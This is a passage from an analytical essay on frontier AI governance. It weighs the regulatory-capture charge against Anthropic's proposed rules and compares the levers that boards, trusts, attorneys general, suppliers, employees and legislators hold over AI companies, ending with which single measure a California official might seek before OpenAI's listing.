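*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The charge depends on four premises, and Sacks's wording implies the last.

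1. Complying with the plan would cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company.
2. Large developers could absorb that cost and small ones could not.
3. The rules would apply to small developers.
4. Anthropic would gain more from weaker competition than the rules would cost it.

Some of the costs would be fixed. If testing, evaluators and lawyers cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 percent of the revenue of a startup with sales of $50 million. Sacks adds that a large developer can spread the cost over a single family of models, while many other businesses are building small custom ones.

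It is less clear that those businesses would have to comply. Amodei's outline covers only companies near the frontier, so the charge depends on how a bill defines the frontier. Sacks had raised this in October about a draft that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, the training would cost $14 million, which many startups can afford, and the price will keep falling. So Sacks was right that the threshold would eventually cover companies far from the frontier. He also accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. A revenue threshold like California's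 would meet much of his objection.

The premise that Anthropic would benefit is the hardest to settle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while winning it, and argues that nobody should trust Amodei with so much power. Rules that slowed everyone might preserve Anthropic's lead, but they might also delay the products it needs to sell to pay its computing suppliers.

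Sacks has interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes him, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI. Neither his investments nor Anthropic's profits refute the arguments that he and Amodei make. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his alternative is to let lawsuits over harmful products discipline the companies. That would spare startups the cost of getting approval. But a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst accidents least. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation.

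### Telling a barrier from a restraint

A company's motives for sponsoring a rule are hard to observe, but the rule's text and the company's behaviour give evidence of them. A rule meant to shut out rivals would probably cost entrants more than it costs its sponsor, and the sponsor would probably oppose exemptions for small companies. A rule that restrains its sponsor should prevent it from doing something profitable that it would otherwise do. Support from other large companies is weak evidence either way, because they might all profit from keeping newcomers out.

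| Part of Amodei's plan | How it would restrain Anthropic | How it could shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | It would have to examine models before using them internally | Paperwork could burden startups if the law covers them |
| Outside tests and the power to block | An agency could stop its most valuable training run | Testers might demand safeguards that only the largest companies can afford |
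| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders would see its research and its mistakes | A newcomer would have to admit them as soon as it reached the frontier |
| Waiting period | It would lose some of the benefit of each new model | Companies that were catching up might have to wait too |
| Capability thresholds | The leader would normally reach each threshold first | The leader's own safeguards could become the required standard |

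The effect of the waiting period depends on how it is drafted. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival, and both must wait 60 days whenever they train a model that is much better than their own last one. Both lose 60 days, and Anthropic keeps its lead. If the wait applied only to models better than any that already existed, the rival could match Anthropic's model without waiting, and the lead might shrink to about 30 days. Amodei's outline leaves open which models would trigger the wait. If Anthropic lobbied for the version that reduced its own lead, this would be good evidence against the charge of capture.

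Anthropic's record so far counts somewhat against the charge. It supported SB 53, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. Amodei has also asked Congress not to override stricter state laws, whereas a company that wanted to escape regulation would usually prefer one weak federal rule. But a large company can comply with 50 different state laws more easily than a startup can, so leaving states free to regulate could also protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

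The company's voluntary steps are harder to interpret. Postponing a training run by six weeks sets the company back whether or not Congress acts, which makes it more credible than an essay. But Anthropic may have chosen 14 days instead of 60 to 90 because it fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait, or because it wants credit for a restraint that hardly affects it. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but one morning's price can't show whether they expected weaker competition, doubted that Congress would act or were responding to other news.

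Alongside the five principles, Amodei calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the charge fits this proposal better than it fits most of the principles. The controls would hold back foreign competitors and cost Anthropic little, since it does not sell chips. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That may be a good reason for the controls, but his support for them is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a rule that hurt its own business.

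## Which levers work, and how to choose among them

Amodei's plan needs an act of Congress. Until one passes, officials, investors and employees who want AI companies to take more care have to choose among smaller levers. The table compares the nine cases using the five questions for judging how strong a lever is.

| Case | Who holds the power? | What triggers it? | What does the holder know? | What does using it cost the holder? | Who can undo it? |
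|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Four of six directors | A majority vote, at any time | What managers tell them | Their seats, and possibly the company | Staff and Microsoft, who did so in four days |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Two attorneys general | A change in the charity's control or assets | What they ask for in a review | Staff time, and local jobs if the company leaves | A court, or a successor who doesn't enforce the terms |
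| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | An appointment or a board vote | What they request and what directors pass on | No money, but possibly the trust itself | A large enough majority of stockholders |
| Founder control | Founders with most of the votes | Nothing, they can act at any time | A great deal, if they run the company | Part of any fall in the share price | Nobody inside the company |
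| Suppliers that own shares | Microsoft, Google and Amazon | A new contract, a missed target or a breach | How much computing the company uses, less about its tests | Lost sales and a less valuable stake | Another supplier, given time |
| Safety promises | The company's leaders | A test result or a rival's move | The company's own test results | Customers, and perhaps the lead | The same leaders |
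| Employees | Researchers and engineers | Nothing, but they need numbers | A lot about their own projects | Salary and unvested shares | Managers who can replace them |
| The Pentagon | The secretary of war | A contract | How the model performs, little about its training | A useful model | Courts, in part |
| Laws | Legislators, then regulators | A vote, then a violation | What companies must report | Attack advertisements at the next election | A later legislature, or Congress overriding a state |

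In most of the disputes, the winner controlled something the company needed soon and could not get elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI needed its staff's skills and Microsoft's computers. In 2025 its investors were waiting for an assurance that only the attorneys general could give. The Pentagon accounted for a small part of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could refuse its terms and go to court.

The people who know most about a danger also tend to lose most from a delay. Executives and researchers see the test results, but they also own shares in the company. Trustees, outside directors and attorneys general lose little by insisting on caution, but they rely on insiders to tell them when it is needed.

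The levers differ in how long their effects last. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the state's consent, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy. The levers also differ in direction, since founders, suppliers and the Pentagon can use their power to demand faster development as well as more care.

At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, only outsiders can force a change. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay at least $12 billion, and up to $17.1 billion, to settle accusations by 47 states and other US jurisdictions that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. It also agreed to change the design of its products for under-age users, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). Founder Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes could not make the states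 drop their claims. But the settlement came after the alleged harm, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the public needs rules that apply before harm occurs.

### The argument for mission guardians

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave power to people who are supposed to put the mission before profit. The argument that this makes the public safer has four premises.

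1. The guardians want the right thing.
2. They know enough to recognise a dangerous decision.
3. They can make their own decisions stick.
4. Their caution does not simply hand the lead to a less careful rival.

If each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be only 41 percent. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If guardians can't enforce their decisions, little may change, but holding back one company while a careless rival overtakes it can make everyone less safe.

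The premise about motives is plausible for people with no financial stake, but weaker for OpenAI's current guardians. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman sits on the Foundation's board and holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Honest guardians may also disagree about what the mission requires. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies' shared commitment to the public interest hides a lack of agreement on what it demands. A trustee who thinks a careful company must stay ahead will approve releases that another trustee would stop. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

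The cases give more reason to doubt that guardians know enough. OpenAI's directors did not hear about ChatGPT before its release, and nobody has shown that the safety committee knew of the suspicious activity that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe to release. The safety committee can overrule that decision, but much of its information comes from the people it oversees.

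Giving the board its own experts would be a fairly cheap remedy for this problem. Fan and Nguyen want every AI startup to have a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, who would consult outside specialists and order regular audits. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a board that knows enough to choose for itself 20 percent of the time can expect a payoff of 0.52B. If its own experts raised that to 50 percent and managers worked as hard as before, the payoff would rise to 0.70B. Three part-time directors probably couldn't make the board that well informed without full-time staff.

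Guardians' decisions have not always held. The OpenAI board's 2023 decision was reversed within days, but the safety committee has since delayed two models, and its chair could recall no pushback. Those delays may have cost OpenAI little money. In October 2025 the company agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune reported, and it must earn or raise that money whoever sits on the committee. Weiss argues that only "fundamentalists", who would put minimising risk above everything else, could resist all such pressure. But they would also block products that do far more good than harm, so society shouldn't want them as guardians.

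Whether a cautious company loses its lead to a careless rival depends mainly on how long it delays. No guardian at an American company can slow the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the Future of Life Institute lists as for-profit companies. A leading American company could probably delay for several weeks and stay ahead of these developers, but it might fall behind its American rivals.

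The argument therefore works best when guardians who have their own experts order a short delay at a company with cash and a lead. Those are favourable conditions, but a few weeks can be enough to fix a security flaw or finish a test.

### Weiss's two conditions

Weiss sets two conditions for governments to encourage or require guardians. First, guardians must change safety decisions at a range of AI startups, not only at rare exceptions. Second, the loss of money, talent and useful inventions must not outweigh the gain in safety.

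The cost arises because guardians take over rights that investors and founders normally rely on. Venture capital firms want a say in when a startup is sold, and they may pay less for shares if a guardian controls that decision. Suppose a startup needs $20 million. Investors who value the existing business at $80 million would take 20 percent of the company, but if the guardian's powers lowered their valuation to $60 million, they would take 25 percent. Founders may also put less into a company if a guardian can dismiss them on debatable safety grounds.

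Few startups have tried even the mildest version. Weiss cites a study that counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) from 2013 to 2019, when venture capital firms made about 50,000 investments overall. The low share could reflect founders' lack of interest as much as investors' resistance.

Weiss concludes that the idea is "very fragile" and that officials should not treat it as a benchmark. They should look at who actually controls the cash, computing power and staff. Companies with famous founders can persuade investors to accept unusual terms, but most startups can't. A company can also give up little by adopting a weak structure and still get good publicity.

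Anthropic's listing is hard to interpret because investors could have had different reasons for buying shares in a company where a trust elects most of the directors. They may have believed the trust would improve the company's decisions, wanted the shares badly enough to tolerate the trust, or expected that it would never cost them much.

Requiring a structure to work across many companies seems too strict for AGI. Only a few companies are near the frontier, and they have the bargaining power to adopt unusual structures. A structure that worked at five companies could be valuable even if it would ruin an ordinary software startup. Weiss also counts slower innovation as a loss to society. That is reasonable for most products, but delaying a model that might cause a catastrophe could be a structure's main benefit. However, frontier companies also need the most outside capital, so their guardians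 face the strongest pressure to give way.

Weiss suggests that professional guardians could serve several startups and spread the cost of experts across them. The guardians would also see how different companies handle the same danger. But if the companies chose and paid them, the guardians would have a reason to avoid upsetting their clients. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning guardians to companies and collecting the fees itself.

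### Do different structures lead to different decisions?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, goes further than Weiss. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute, compares the missions and conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit and Anthropic has a trust, yet Lévesque finds that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". The explanation is the cost of AI, which keeps companies looking for money and makes it hard to put the mission first when that would hurt their finances.

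Lévesque proposes giving outsiders more ways to enforce the mission. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, points to shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Lévesque expects a stock market listing to strengthen both levers but further weaken a company's incentive to put its mission above profit.

Securities law looks more useful than shareholder voting, although it punishes misleading statements and not recklessness. Shareholders can't outvote the founders at Meta or choose the directors at OpenAI, and many would vote for faster development if they could.

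The finding that structure makes little difference is harder to assess. The three companies face similar pressures, so they could behave alike in general even if their structures changed some decisions. A better test would compare their responses to the same request. The Pentagon's demand that companies allow all lawful uses of their models comes close, since Anthropic refused it while Google and OpenAI agreed to supply the military. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that structure may explain part of the difference. On this account, Anthropic's business exists mainly to pursue a social mission, whereas OpenAI increasingly separates its business from the philanthropy it funds, and so has less reason to turn down a contract because it can satisfy its mission by giving money away.

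But as far as is known, Anthropic's structure permitted the refusal without requiring it. An interviewee told Time that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Comparing OpenAI with xAI gives a better answer to Lévesque. Both companies tried to loosen a commitment to the public, but only OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general, and it ultimately left its nonprofit formally in control. OpenAI's structure mattered because it gave outsiders with no financial stake a right to object.

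### Four tests for a lever

Political economy helps predict which measures a company will accept and which will last. Anyone choosing a lever can ask four questions about it.

1. Who gains from it, and who pays?
2. Can the people who pay organise to reverse it?
3. Does it bind rivals too?
4. Does the company need somebody's permission at the moment?

Safety measures tend to do badly on the first two. Suppose a delay costs 1,000 employees $500,000 each and is worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $3 billion and the employees lose $500 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But the employees work together and could all sign a letter over a weekend, while hardly anyone will campaign for $10. To correct this imbalance, a board could compensate the staff, or legislators could assign an official to defend the measure.

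The attorneys general of California and Delaware have ongoing oversight of OpenAI. According to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*, the company's senior staff must report to them every quarter on progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit's directors must do so twice a year. Someone who opposes a safety measure therefore has to outlast officials who check on the company regularly and can go to court.

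A measure costs each company less when it also binds rivals, because customers can't avoid it by switching. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two campaigns that differed in this way. Google's workers leaked information about Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Google left the project, but other suppliers remained free to do the work. The campaign against police use of facial recognition began when nonprofits published research that encouraged activism by workers and investors. The protests of 2020 added to the pressure, and several competing companies changed their practices.

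The question about permission is mainly about timing. A restructuring may need an attorney general's agreement, and a merger may need clearance from a competition authority. A listing requires a registration statement that the Securities and Exchange Commission has reviewed, and a contract needs a supplier's or customer's signature. DeepMind's founders could bargain with Google before they sold the company but had little to offer afterwards. Officials also have to start early. The Delaware Department of Justice spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's plan, so an official who waited until a company set a listing date might finish too late.

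Someone who controls a permission can demand only certain things in return. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can make a company disclose a risk but has no general power to make the company reduce it. A permission can also be used to discourage caution, as the Pentagon's contract was.

### One measure before a listing

Suppose an official in California's attorney general's office has time to negotiate only one measure before OpenAI's listing, which the company expects in 2027. The state probably can't block a listing that doesn't change the Foundation's rights. But it is still investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would much rather sell shares without an open dispute with its main charity regulator. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's business dealings before the listing, according to the *OpenAI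 Report Card*. So the official has some leverage, though less than Bonta had in 2025.

The three options are:

- separate directors, so that at least six of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board;
- published safety decisions, with the safety committee giving its reasons within 30 days whenever it approves, delays or stops a model;
- whistleblower protection, extended by contract to the contractors and outside testers whom SB 53 leaves out.

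| | Separate directors | Published safety decisions | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Directors who lose a seat, and executives who lose allies | Executives, and the company if rivals learn from the reports | Managers whose mistakes come out |
| How could they weaken it? | By choosing friendly new directors | By writing vague reports | By quietly ending contracts |
| Does it bind rivals? | No | Only if a law requires it | Only if a law requires it |
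| Could the state easily get it later? | Probably not | Yes, by changing the law | Yes, by changing the law |
| Rank for making OpenAI safer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank for slowing the industry | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the aim is to make OpenAI itself safer, the first priority should be more Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are separate in this way now, and the two finance executives who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards. With six separate directors, the Foundation could replace the company's board without the vote of anyone who sits on it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

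Research on foundation-owned businesses, which are more common in Europe, gives this choice some support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some separation between a foundation's directors and the managers of its business helps stop profit from taking over. But it also cites evidence that these businesses do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners", which is hard for people who know little about the company. A possible model is the position of Paul Christiano, who sits only on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

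The obvious danger is that, as in 2023, independent directors would have the votes but lack information and allies. Fried and Reiter would add that these directors could do great damage because OpenAI's investors have no kill switch. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce that risk. The official could respond by asking for observer seats and a small technical staff as part of the same measure. If OpenAI refused, the case for putting separate directors first would be much weaker.

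Publishing the committee's decisions would help outsiders more directly. Aprill points out that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. If the rule had applied in 2026, the public might have learned whether the committee had approved the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and on what evidence. After a listing, investors could also sue OpenAI over a false report. But the committee might write as little as possible, and it would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

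Whistleblower protection comes last here because SB 53 already covers OpenAI's employees. The legislature could extend the law to contractors next year without asking OpenAI, and it could require published decisions the same way. The state would find it harder to redesign the board of a listed company whose investors had bought shares on the old terms. An official who thought the legislature would never act, or that OpenAI would fill the new board seats with friends of its managers, should choose published decisions rather than new board seats.

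### If the aim is to slow the whole industry

The ranking reverses if the official wants every leading company to slow down. Suppose five companies pose equal risks. A measure that cuts the risk at one company by 20 percent reduces the total by 4 percent. A law that cuts the risk at all five by only 5 percent reduces the total by 5 percent, and no company gains an advantage over the others. Separate directors at OpenAI would bind no other company, and if they slowed OpenAI alone, a less careful company might move ahead.

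None of the three measures would slow the industry by itself, but they could help enforce a common limit, which would soon collapse if companies could cheat in secret. Whistleblower protection is the most useful for this, because a company that broke the limit would need many employees and contractors to stay silent. Publishing decisions is the next most useful, because it would let every company compare its record with its rivals', but a company that cheated could leave out the important decision. Publishing might also show competitors that they were almost level, which could make them speed up.

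The official can't bind the whole industry by bargaining with OpenAI, but could ask the company to support a law that would. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor calling for a stronger SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The single measure could be OpenAI's public commitment to back an amendment that protects contractors and outside testers at every large developer. A company that already follows a costly rule has a reason to want its competitors to follow it too, so OpenAI might lobby for the amendment more willingly than it would give up control of its own board.

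California's protections would do little for an engineer in Beijing or Hangzhou. A slowdown long enough for Chinese developers to catch up would need an agreement with China and a way for each country to check on the other's companies.
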